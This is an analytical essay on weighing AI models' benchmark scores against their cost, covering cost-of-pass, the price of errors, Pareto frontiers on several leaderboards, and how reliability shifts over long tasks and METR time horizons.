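In *Claw-Eval* (2026), which tests agents, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8 percent of the general tasks in all three trials, at $0.63 per trial. GLM-5-Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.ai, solved 57.1 percent at $0.11. It therefore achieved 81 percent of the leader's score for 17 percent of the price. Each task solved in all three trials cost $0.58 with GLM-5-Turbo and $2.67 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the cheaper model kept most of its price advantage by this stricter measure.

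*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports less stable results for eighteen models on 507 business workflow tasks, with 20 trials per task. GPT-5.6-sol had the lowest cost per success, at about 13 cents, but ranked third on cost per task solved in all 20 trials. The older GPT-5.4 ranked first on that second measure, at $6.80, and GPT-6 Astra ranked second, at $7.45, up from eighth on cost per success.

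The cost ranking of A and B could reverse in the same way. If each model has the same chance of success on every task and every trial, A has a 73 percent chance of solving a given task in three trials out of three, and B has a 37 percent chance. B still costs less per task solved every time, at $0.80 against $4.12, because its trials are so much cheaper. From 11 trials on, A costs less. With 20 trials, the chance of solving a task every time falls to 12 percent for A and 0.14 percent for B, and the cost per task solved every time rises to about $164 for A and $1,427 for B.

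If B instead always solves the same 72 tasks and A the same 90, B remains eight times cheaper regardless of the number of trials. The user could then learn which tasks B can handle and give it only those. A near-top model is therefore worth more when its failures are predictable, but an average score doesn't show whether they are.

### Intelligence as efficiency

A more philosophical argument for B is that intelligence is a kind of efficiency. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill at a task is not enough to show intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. If one person practices chess for 100 hours and plays as well as someone who has practiced for 10,000, the first seems to have learned more intelligently.

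The definition has four parts. Scope is the range of tasks the system can become skilled at. Generalisation difficulty is how far those tasks differ from anything the system has seen before. Priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. A system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill across difficult, unfamiliar tasks with less prior knowledge and less experience.

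Dollars per task don't measure any of this. B might be cheap because its developer trained it on an enormous amount of data, perhaps including A's answers, so that it uses little computation per task afterwards. By Chollet's definition, that would count against it. An extreme case is a lookup table that stores the correct answer to every question on a benchmark. It would score 100 percent at almost no cost, but it could not learn anything.

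The case for using dollars is stronger when the tasks are new to the model. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs benchmarks based on Chollet's ideas, began reporting cost alongside scores with its second benchmark. It argues that brute-force search could eventually solve such puzzles, and that cost is the most direct way to compare the efficiency of people and AI. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stays closer to the original definition by comparing how many actions AI systems and people need to work out and complete an unfamiliar environment.

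Chollet's definition therefore supports the idea that a score should come with a measure of what went into it, but it doesn't support B in particular. To show that B was more intelligent than A, its defenders would have to show that it learned more efficiently, which inference cost doesn't measure.

### Work that is only worth doing cheaply

The practical argument is stronger. Some jobs involve so many items that using the top model would cost more than the job is worth, so its higher score doesn't help there.

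Benjamin Dichter gave an example in August 2026 in CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*. CatalystNeuro, which makes neuroscience software, wanted to know how often scientists reuse datasets from the DANDI Archive, a public collection of neuroscience data. It had a model read about 10,000 papers and judge whether each had really reused the data. The company used a model that had been among the best in the spring, and the work cost a little over $100, or about a cent per paper. At March prices, it would have cost several thousand dollars, and the company could have afforded to check only a sample.

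Dichter's summary is that "the ceiling unlocks new kinds of tasks; the floor unlocks volume". He says that when he uses agents to write code, he has focused almost entirely on capability, because better work is worth the money. The same person can reasonably prefer the more capable model for one job and the cheaper one for another.

Reading more papers is not always an advantage, however. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 papers reused the data, and each model is as likely to be wrong about those papers as about the rest. For $1,000, B can read all 10,000 papers and A can read a random 1,000. B finds 720 cases of reuse and A finds 90. But B also reports 2,520 false cases, compared with 90 for A, and someone has to find and remove them.

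B is more useful to someone who wants to find as many cases as possible and can check them quickly. If the aim is only to estimate how common reuse is, A's sample is probably good enough, and its answers need less correction.

### Who notices the wrong answers

The main objection to valuing B more is that cost-of-pass assumes someone notices every failure, at no cost, and tries again. The price of error favors A once a wrong answer costs more than $5, and it disagrees with cost-of-pass because it assumes that wrong answers go unnoticed.

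Both are versions of the average-loss formula, which in these symbols, with waiting time left out, is c + (1 − p) × E. If the only consequence of an error is that the user has to start again, its price is the cost of obtaining a correct answer from the same model, c ÷ p. Putting that in place of E gives:

c + (1 − p) × (c ÷ p) = c ÷ p

Cost-of-pass therefore implies that an error costs $1.11 when A makes it and 14 cents when B does. Both figures are well below $5, so B wins. The lower figure for B makes sense if the user discards wrong answers and tries again, but an unnoticed wrong answer does the same damage whichever model produced it. Zellinger and Thomson make a related criticism, that cost-of-pass is numerically similar to using one fixed price of error for every purpose.

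Most real checks catch some errors and miss others. Let m be the share of wrong answers that the check misses, and suppose that the user retries after every error it catches, that a retry has the usual chance of success, and that the check never rejects a correct answer. The average cost L of getting an answer that passes the check is then:

L = c + (1 − p) × [m × E + (1 − m) × L]

When m is 0, this reduces to cost-of-pass, and when m is 1, it becomes the average loss based on the price of error. If an error that gets through costs $50, the results for A and B are:

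| Share of errors missed | Average cost with A | Average cost with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1.11 | $0.14 |
| 7.2% | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| 50% | $3.68 | $8.26 |
| 100% | $6.00 | $14.10 |

B is the better buy only if the check catches at least about 93 percent of errors. If an error costs $10, the check can miss 41 percent of errors before A becomes the better buy.

Checking can also be expensive, and B needs more of it. The user has to check every attempt, and a correct answer takes 1.39 attempts on average with B and 1.11 with A. Even if the checks are perfect, A becomes cheaper overall once each check costs more than $3.50, or seven minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their main results leave out the costs of checking and of failed answers, and explain how users could add them.

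Erol and colleagues also show what can go wrong without these costs. They told Llama-3.1-8B to pick answers at random on the graduate-level science questions, which are multiple choice with four options. A random guess is right a quarter of the time and costs almost nothing, so the cost-of-pass was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real result. The guesser is useless in practice, because a user would already have to know the answer to tell which guess was right. They suggest excluding such systems, shuffling the options and requiring consistent answers, or penalizing failure.

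Even automatic tests of code miss some errors. Kapoor and colleagues also tried a cascade on HumanEval, which sent a problem to a more expensive model whenever a cheaper model's code failed an example test. The cascade cost 27 cents and solved 85.0 percent of the problems, while GPT-4 alone cost $1.93 and solved 89.6 percent. Some of the cheaper models' code passed the example tests but was still wrong.

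Buyers can test their own check by having an expert review a sample of the answers that passed it. If errors cost $50 each and the expert finds that more than about 3 in 100 of B's passing answers are wrong, A is the better buy, even though it costs ten times as much per attempt.

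## The case for publishing the whole trade-off, and how leaderboards do it

Whether A or B is the better buy depends on facts that an evaluator can't know about every reader: what an error costs, how many errors a check catches, what an expert charges to finish the failed tasks, and how many times in a row the model has to succeed. A hospital and an online shop could read the same benchmark and correctly choose different models, so any single ranking would mislead one of them. People who favour publishing the whole trade-off conclude that evaluators should report every model's score and cost, point out the models that another model beats on both, and let buyers choose among the rest.

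### Finding the frontier

A model makes no sense on either count if another model dominates it. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier.

Finding the frontier models takes one pass through a list sorted by price, cheapest first, with the higher score first where prices are equal. A model is on the frontier if it beats the best score so far. Any other model is dominated, unless it exactly matches a frontier model on both score and price.

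Suppose we add three more models to A and B. C solves 78 percent of the tasks at 70 cents per attempt, D solves 10 percent at a tenth of a cent, and F solves 70 percent at 40 cents.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Score | Best score among cheaper models | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | $0.001 | 10% | none | Yes |
| B | $0.10 | 72% | 10% | Yes |
| F | $0.40 | 70% | 72% | No |
| C | $0.70 | 78% | 72% | Yes |
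| A | $1.00 | 90% | 78% | Yes |

F costs four times as much as B and solves fewer tasks. Because the average loss adds the cost of attempts to the cost of errors, F can't be the best buy at any price of error. Buyers may also care about other things. A hospital that can't send patient records to an outside company might still choose F if F were an open-weight model and B were not.

### Mixing two models

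C is on the frontier, but most buyers can do better. Suppose a buyer sends each task to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3, choosing at random. Then:

average cost = 2/3 × $1.00 + 1/3 × $0.10 = $0.70

average score = 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 72% = 84%

The mixture costs the same as C and solves six more tasks per hundred. By changing the probabilities, the buyer can reach any point on the straight line between B and A. An evaluator can therefore draw the frontier by joining models with straight lines and leaving out any model that falls below one. The area under such a frontier is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the area stays inside it.

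The slope of each line is the price of one more correct answer. Moving from B to A adds 90 cents per task and raises the chance of success by 0.18, which is $5 per extra correct answer, the same as the break-even price of error. Moving from D to B adds 9.9 cents per task and raises the chance of success by 0.62, or about 16 cents per extra correct answer. So of these models, D is the best buy when an error costs less than about 16 cents, B when it costs between that and $5, and A when it costs more than $5.

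C is never the best buy by this measure. Moving from B to C costs $10 for each extra correct answer, while moving from C to A costs only $2.50, so anyone willing to pay for C should also be willing to pay for A.

However, a mixture reaches its average cost and score only over many tasks. Someone with a single task gets either A or B. Someone who can't spend more than 80 cents on any one task can't use A, and for that person C is the best choice when an error costs more than $10. The mixture also ignores what each task is, and systems that take the task into account can sometimes beat the straight line.

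### Why score per dollar fails

Ranking models by score divided by cost puts D first by a wide margin, even though it fails nine tasks out of ten. D gives 100 correct answers per dollar, compared with 7.2 for B and 0.9 for A. This ratio is the inverse of cost-of-pass and, like it, treats failures as if they cost nothing beyond another attempt.

With real models, a ranking by points per dollar can depend almost entirely on cost. In the June 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 points at 4 cents per task, or 1,100 points per dollar, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 points at $1.78 per task, or 31 points per dollar. Opus 4.8 would still have ranked lower with a perfect score of 100 at the same cost, which comes to 56 points per dollar.

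Rounding also makes the ratio imprecise when costs are very low. A cost listed as 4 cents could be between 3.5 and 4.5 cents, so the ratio of 1,100 could be between about 980 and 1,260. The ratio is undefined for models that are free to use, and Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* lists two models, K2 Horizon 375B A23B and Command A+, at $0.00 per task.

Subtracting the cost from the score works better than dividing one by the other, if the score is first multiplied by the value of a correct answer. But someone has to choose that value, and the result is the average loss again, with a price of error built in. Every formula that combines score and cost into one number sets an exchange rate between them. Even a ranking by score alone does so, because it treats one more point as worth any amount of money. The strongest reason to publish the two numbers separately is that buyers can then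 use their own rate.

### The limits of a frontier

A frontier can't settle the argument about A and B, because both are on it. It rules out F, and also C if mixing is allowed, but the buyer still has to choose among the rest. Supporters of publishing the trade-off would reply that the frontier is meant to leave that choice to the buyer. Still, a frontier can show that one model is more impressive than another only when the first dominates the second.

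Being on the frontier can also mean very little. The cheapest model is always on it, however weak, as D shows, and so is the highest-scoring model, however expensive. When a developer announces that its new model is "on the Pareto frontier", readers still need to know where on the frontier it is and how far it stands above its neighbours.

Tiny differences in score can decide which systems are on the frontier. Among the programming agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested, LDB was on the frontier only because it scored 0.1 points more than the much cheaper warming strategy. Solving one more problem in one of its five runs would have raised warming's score by 0.12 points, which might have been enough to remove LDB from the frontier. A chart that shows only whether a system is on the frontier doesn't show how small the margin was.

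### Artificial Analysis

Leaderboards that report cost usually display it next to a ranking by score. Artificial Analysis, for example, ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which is based entirely on nine evaluations, so cost has no effect on the ranking. Costs appear in separate charts, one of which plots index score against cost per task, with a Pareto line and a shaded "most attractive quadrant" for models that are cheap and good.

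Artificial Analysis has changed its definition of cost per task since June, when it divided the total cost of running the index by the number of tasks. By September, it was weighting each evaluation's cost in the same way as its score, according to its *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Its *Benchmarking Methodology* gives the current definition in more detail. For each evaluation, the company multiplies the tokens a model used by their prices and divides by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the evaluations' weights in the index.

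This matters because the evaluations differ greatly in size. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, 3,000 of the index's 5,156 tasks come from a test of factual knowledge and 91 come from AA-Briefcase, which consists of long office projects. Each evaluation has 15 percent of the weight. Suppose a factual question costs 1 cent and a Briefcase project costs $10. The plain average cost per task across those two evaluations would be about 30 cents, and the equally weighted average would be about $5. The plain average gives most of its weight to the short questions because there are more of them, while the weighted average counts the two evaluations equally, as the index score does.

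When Willison described the chart in August, its cost axis ran from 2 cents to $3 on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. This scale makes cheap models easier to tell apart, but a straight line between two models on it doesn't show what a mixture of them would achieve. Halfway between B and A on a logarithmic axis is about 32 cents. A straight line would suggest a score of 81 percent there, but a mixture with that average cost would score only 76 percent.

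The biggest recent change on the chart came on 17 November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, level with GPT-6 Astra, at about 15 percent of the cost per task. GPT-6 Astra cost $6.24 per task at max effort, so GPT-6.2 Sol must have cost about 94 cents. Most of the saving comes from its list price, which is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's and would have cut the cost to 20 percent if both models had used the same tokens.

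So on this index, GPT-6.2 Sol dominates GPT-6 Astra at every effort level. Even at low effort, GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 and scored only 43. A buyer who had turned down the effort to save money could now get the full 57 points from GPT-6.2 Sol for less. However, the highest scores had also risen. GPT-6.2 Astra, released alongside GPT-6.2 Sol, scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still.

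A model that beats another on the overall index at the same price may still be worse at a particular job. GPT-6.2 Sol has the same price as its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, and scored two points higher on the Intelligence Index. On the company's separate index for coding agents, it scored three points lower, mainly because its score fell 14 points on a test of answering questions about code, where it left out key facts more often. Someone who mainly needs answers to such questions might do better to keep the older model.

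Artificial Analysis also draws a frontier that uses output tokens per task instead of cost. OpenAI's models make up most of both frontiers. The only other developers on the cost frontier are Anthropic and Meta, and the only other model on the token frontier is Claude Fable 5.2. Meta's models therefore seem to be on the cost frontier because of low prices rather than short answers, and they could drop off it if Meta raised its prices.

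Frontiers like these go out of date quickly. One day after the OpenAI release, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon had slightly outscored Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17 percent lower cost per task, which means Neon dominates Carbon.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be plotted on the same chart. VentureBeat reported that the best scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 introduced harder tests. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on version 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 on version 4.1, but that doesn't mean they are about equally capable. For this reason, Raschka, who republishes the index scores in a gallery of models, records the date he collected them.

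Other companies measure cost on real work instead of a fixed benchmark. In August 2026, Arena added a price per task and a view of the Pareto frontier to its leaderboard for agents. It calculates the price from tasks that users complete in their own sessions. These prices are closer to what buyers will pay, but comparing them is fair only if each model gets a similar mix of easy and difficult tasks.

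### Game Arena

Game Arena, from Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, has language models play games against each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 matches between 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The ten games include chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game for teams.

They turn the results into ratings like those used in chess, with every game counting equally. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected score in a match, counting a draw as half a win, is:

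expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 63 points, for example, gives an expected score of 59 percent.

The cost figure is the average cost of a turn. Because a turn costs far more in some games than in others, Plomecka and colleagues first divide a model's cost in each game by the average for that game. They then take the geometric mean of these ratios, so a model with half the average cost in one game and twice the average in another comes out as average. Finally, they multiply that mean by 7.94 cents, the average cost of a turn across all the games.

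Cost doesn't affect the ranking, but a separate table lists it and marks the models on the frontier. There are six:

| Model | Rating | Cost per turn (cents) | Expected score against the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 77.8 | 0.13 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 119.2 | 0.23 | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 210.6 | 1.04 | 63% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278.4 | 2.40 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361.1 | 7.24 | 62% |
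| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424.1 | 27.74 | 59% |

The table shows buyers how expensive the last step in rating is. Gemini 4 Carbon costs almost four times as much per turn as Gemini 4 Argon, and its expected share of the points in matches between them is 59 percent. Moving from GPT-6 Luna to Claude Haiku 5.5 gains about two-thirds as many rating points for only a tenth of a cent more per turn.

Plomecka and colleagues draw the frontier as a series of steps rather than joining the models with straight lines. That makes sense for ratings, because a random mixture of two models averages their chances of winning, not their ratings. All six models would also be on a straight-line frontier, because each extra cent buys fewer rating points than the one before, falling from about 414 at the cheap end to 3 at the expensive end.

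GPT-6 Luna has the lowest rating of all 39 models and is on the frontier only because it is the cheapest. Dividing score by cost has another problem here, because the zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary. On the scale in the table, GPT-6 Luna has about 600 rating points for each cent of cost, the most of any model. Plomecka and colleagues also describe a version of the scale that sets the weakest model to zero. On that version, the same match results would give GPT-6 Luna zero points per cent and put it last.

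At the other end, Claude Fable 5.2 narrowly misses the frontier. It has a rating of 356.1 and costs 13.17 cents per turn, so Gemini 4 Argon dominates it. But the 95 percent confidence intervals for their ratings overlap (348.6 to 363.5 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 354.3 to 368.1 for Gemini 4 Argon), so Claude Fable 5.2 might be the slightly stronger player and belong on the frontier. Few buyers should care, since they would pay nearly twice as much for an advantage too small to confirm even with all those matches.

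Settling such close calls is expensive. Game Arena's scheduling system stops arranging matches between two models once there is enough evidence to tell which is better. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other used 96 percent of the matches available to them, compared with 16 percent for pairs at least 500 points apart. Even with these savings, the whole evaluation cost $1.438 million. An evaluator with a smaller budget would have to accept more uncertainty about which models are on the frontier.

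Which models are on the frontier also depends on which models are tested. Claude Haiku 5.5 is on Game Arena's frontier, but Game Arena has not tested any of Meta's models. According to Artificial Analysis, Meta's Muse Ember matched Haiku 5.5's score on the Intelligence Index at a third of the cost per task. The choice of games can also change which models are on the frontier. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking, but in Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game about completing squares, it came last of the 39 models and cost more per turn than any other.

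The results for nine of the games run to 11 November 2026. The poker results stop at 8 October, and none of the six models on the frontier had played poker by then, so their ratings come from the other nine games. All six joined after Game Arena's first release, so none of the 23 original models remains on the frontier.

### ARC Prize

ARC Prize's testing policy limits a single evaluation run to $10,000, and according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, only systems that cost less than that to run are shown. The leaderboard plots their scores against their cost per task and connects the points for one model at different levels of reasoning. Cost doesn't affect the score of a system below the limit.

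ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, not from what a provider spends to run the model. It bases each result on a single run, which keeps testing affordable for a small nonprofit but gives readers no direct way to tell whether a small lead would appear again in a second run.

The most capable systems already exceed the limit. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent at max effort, at a cost of about $26,000. If applied strictly, the limit would remove this result and any others at the expensive end of the frontier from the chart. People who rank models by capability care most about these results.

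GPT-6 Astra did much better with different software around it. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compared the two. The model scored 99.9 percent for $18,817 with the adapter at high effort, and 62.7 percent for $26,098 with the standard set-up at max. The adapter run scored higher and cost less, so it dominates the standard run. Even with reasoning turned off, the model scored 96.7 percent with the adapter.

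A point on a cost chart therefore describes a model together with the software that runs it. ARC Prize labels the two set-ups and reports their results separately, but people sometimes quote the numbers without the labels. The Next Web points out that people widely compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, although the two scores came from different tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with an adapter by December.

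ARC Prize also runs a competition that treats cost differently, by giving every team the same limited hardware and time and ranking them by score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in twelve hours on four graphics processors. To fit an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters into that budget, the team removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per parameter. On ARC-AGI-3, the entry scored 75.56 percent in nine hours on a single, larger processor. Both scores are from the competition's public leaderboards.

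A fixed budget addresses the concern that a high score may only reflect how much a team spent. It also gives teams a strong reason to make capable models cheap to run. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best 2025 result on ARC-AGI-2 was 24 percent, and Faisal reports a winning score of 91.25 percent for 2026. But a contest at one budget shows only one point on each system's trade-off. It can't show which entry would be best with ten times the hardware, or with a tenth of it.

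### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University, tests agents on nine benchmarks in areas such as programming, science and customer service. It lists agents by accuracy and shows what each run cost. *HAL* argues that one agent can cost 100 times as much as another while being only 1 percent better, and that developers can't see this on a leaderboard that shows only scores.

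HAL's own results include an even more extreme case. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents using OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini both scored 9.2 percent, but the o3 agent cost $111.11 and the o4-mini agent cost $1.74. On a benchmark of airline customer service, two agents tied at 56.0 percent for $42.11 and $11.36. HAL lists the more expensive agent first in both cases, so it doesn't seem to use lower cost even to break ties.

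The front page shows the top three agents on each benchmark, 27 entries in total. For 13 of these, another agent in the same top three is at least as accurate and costs less. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, the winner scored 42.3 percent for $171.07, and the runner-up scored 40.0 percent for $1,577.26. A reader who looked only at the ranking might not notice that the runner-up cost about nine times as much.

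One of HAL's detailed pages, Princeton University's *CORE Agent*, shows one agent's accuracy and cost with different models and whether each combination is on the Pareto frontier for that benchmark. Results also depend on the software around the model. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with Anthropic's Claude Code than with HAL's own agent. With Claude Code, it scored 77.8 percent for $87.16, or 95.5 percent after people corrected errors in the automatic marking, and the HAL team declared the benchmark solved.

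The team has paused adding new models to HAL while it works on measuring how reliable agents are. The best results on its front page come from models released in 2025, which newer ones have overtaken. HAL is still a useful record of how much costs can vary at the same accuracy, but a buyer in December 2026 would need more recent figures to choose a model.

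## What 80 percent of the top score is worth

Both A and B are on the Pareto frontier, so a buyer still has to decide how much the tasks that only A can solve are worth. B gets 80 percent of the top score, but the two models can look nearly equal or far apart depending on the scale, the length of the tasks and the choice of tests.

### Percentages, odds and ratings

B solves 80 percent as many tasks as A, but it fails 2.8 times as often (28 tasks in a hundred, compared with 10). The number of tasks solved matters more to someone who uses the correct answers and discards the rest, while the number of failures matters more to someone who has to deal with the wrong answers.

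A third way to compare them is by their odds, the number of successes for each failure. A's odds are 90 ÷ 10, or 9, and B's are 72 ÷ 28, or about 2.6, so A's are 3.5 times as high. Statisticians often take the logarithm of the odds, which gives a scale with no upper limit. On that scale, A and B differ by the natural logarithm of 3.5, or about 1.25.

The near-top model in each row below has exactly 80 percent of the top score:

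| Top model | Near-top model | How many times as often the near-top model fails | How many times as high the top model's odds are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.02 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 40% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 72% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 79.2% | 20.8 | 26 |

A model with 80 percent of the top score is close to the leader by every measure on a very hard benchmark, but on one that the leader has almost solved, it has a much higher failure rate and much lower odds of success.

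Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of these scales is correct, and that a benchmark usually puts models in roughly the right order but can't show how far apart they are in ability. For an aircraft's autopilot, perhaps only the last fraction of a percent matters, and both A and B would be useless. For a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, perhaps any success would be transformative, and A's higher success rate would be a bonus.

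Ratios of chess-style (Elo) ratings mean even less, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If we treat each benchmark task as an opponent that a model beats by solving it, and A's odds of solving a task are 3.5 times B's, then A leads by 400 × log₁₀(3.5), or 218 points. If A's rating is 1,500, B's is 1,282, or 85 percent of A's. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would raise that to 91 percent without changing any prediction about who beats whom.

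The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, has the same problem. Lewis points out that GPT-5's score rose from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. GPT-5, a model from August 2025, therefore has about 90 percent of GPT-6 Astra's score, but that doesn't mean it can do 90 percent of the work.

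### Small errors over long tasks

A small difference in reliability can become a large one when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ:

| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 97% | 54% | 5% |

The weaker model is 98 percent as reliable as the stronger one on a single step. It finishes two-thirds as many 20-step tasks but only about an eighth as many 100-step tasks.

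Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around and ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to some level s:

number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task, while one that is 97 percent reliable has the same chance on a 23-step task. Sinha and colleagues conclude that benchmarks made of short tasks can understate the value of a better model, since this two-point gain per step triples the length of task it can handle.

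By the same reasoning, on tasks five times as long as those in the benchmark, A would succeed 59 percent of the time (0.90⁵) and B 19 percent (0.72⁵), about a third of A's score. On tasks a fifth as long, A would score 98 percent and B 94 percent, or 96 percent of A's score. A buyer whose work takes much longer than the benchmark tasks can therefore expect a bigger gap than the published one.

This calculation assumes that the chance of a mistake stays the same throughout the task, whatever has happened so far, and that the model cannot repair a mistake. Both assumptions can be wrong.

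Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a simple task. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. On each turn, a model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but without hidden reasoning its accuracy fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A model with constant 99 percent reliability per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

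To find out why, they inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made, and this was also true of larger models. The simple formula therefore overestimates how well such models do on long tasks. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps reasoning models could complete in one turn. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, in second place, completed 432. Both models are now old, but the result shows how far apart two leading models can be on long tasks.

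If models can correct themselves, the formula is too pessimistic. Suppose a model notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm. Each step then ends up right with probability:

1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r)

A model that gets 97 percent of steps right and repairs two-thirds of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99 percent right and repairs none. If neither model can repair mistakes, they finish 5 and 37 percent of 100-step tasks, so the weaker model has 13 percent of the stronger one's score. If both repair 90 percent of their mistakes, they finish 74 and 90 percent of the tasks, and the weaker model has 82 percent of the stronger one's score.

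Correction therefore helps the near-top model most on long tasks, provided it finds its mistakes about as well as the top model does. That is more likely when an outside check, such as a set of software tests, reveals the mistakes. Dividing up the work can also help. *LEAD* (2026), which studied long puzzles made of simple steps, concludes that models need such tasks broken into parts to remain stable.

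### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, directly measures how success changes with task length. It times skilled people on each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

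*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons for public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

A model that succeeds only half the time is not much use for work that nobody checks, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. A user who needed GPT-5 to succeed four times out of five could trust it only with tasks less than a fifth as long. If the same ratio held for a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours, its 80 percent horizon would be about five hours. This is only a rough guess, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons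 of Frontier AI Models* describes the trends at the two success rates as very similar. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

These curves also give another way to interpret the gap between A and B. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's basic formula as:

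log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time)

α depends on the model, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. GPT-5's two horizons imply that β is about 0.56. With that slope, the difference of 1.25 in log-odds between A and B equals 2.2 doublings in task length, so A's time horizon would be more than four times as long as B's.

METR's results also show that task length only partly explains GPT-5's failures. If a constant error rate per step were the only cause, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes, not 25. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, and a buyer can learn to avoid those.

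However, equal multiples of a time horizon are not equal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Treating hours as equal steps is no better because, as Lewis observes, the move from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would then be a bigger advance than everything before Opus 4.5.

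The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, while the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error in the human times would tend to move all the models' horizons in the same direction, so the ratio between two horizons should be more reliable than either one alone.

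The 27-hour figure doesn't apply to work that depends on judgment. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### What an average can hide

Two models with similar overall scores can have very different strengths. GPT-6.2 Sol beat its predecessor on the Intelligence Index but scored three points lower on Artificial Analysis's coding-agent index, mainly because its score on questions about code fell 14 points.

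That test isn't one of the nine in the Intelligence Index, so the drop couldn't have affected the overall score directly. Even a large drop on a test that is in the index can be hard to see in the overall score. According to Artificial Analysis, its tests of workflow automation and of answering questions about long PDF documents each count for 5 percent of the index. A 40-point drop on either would lower the index by only two points, and a small improvement elsewhere could offset it.

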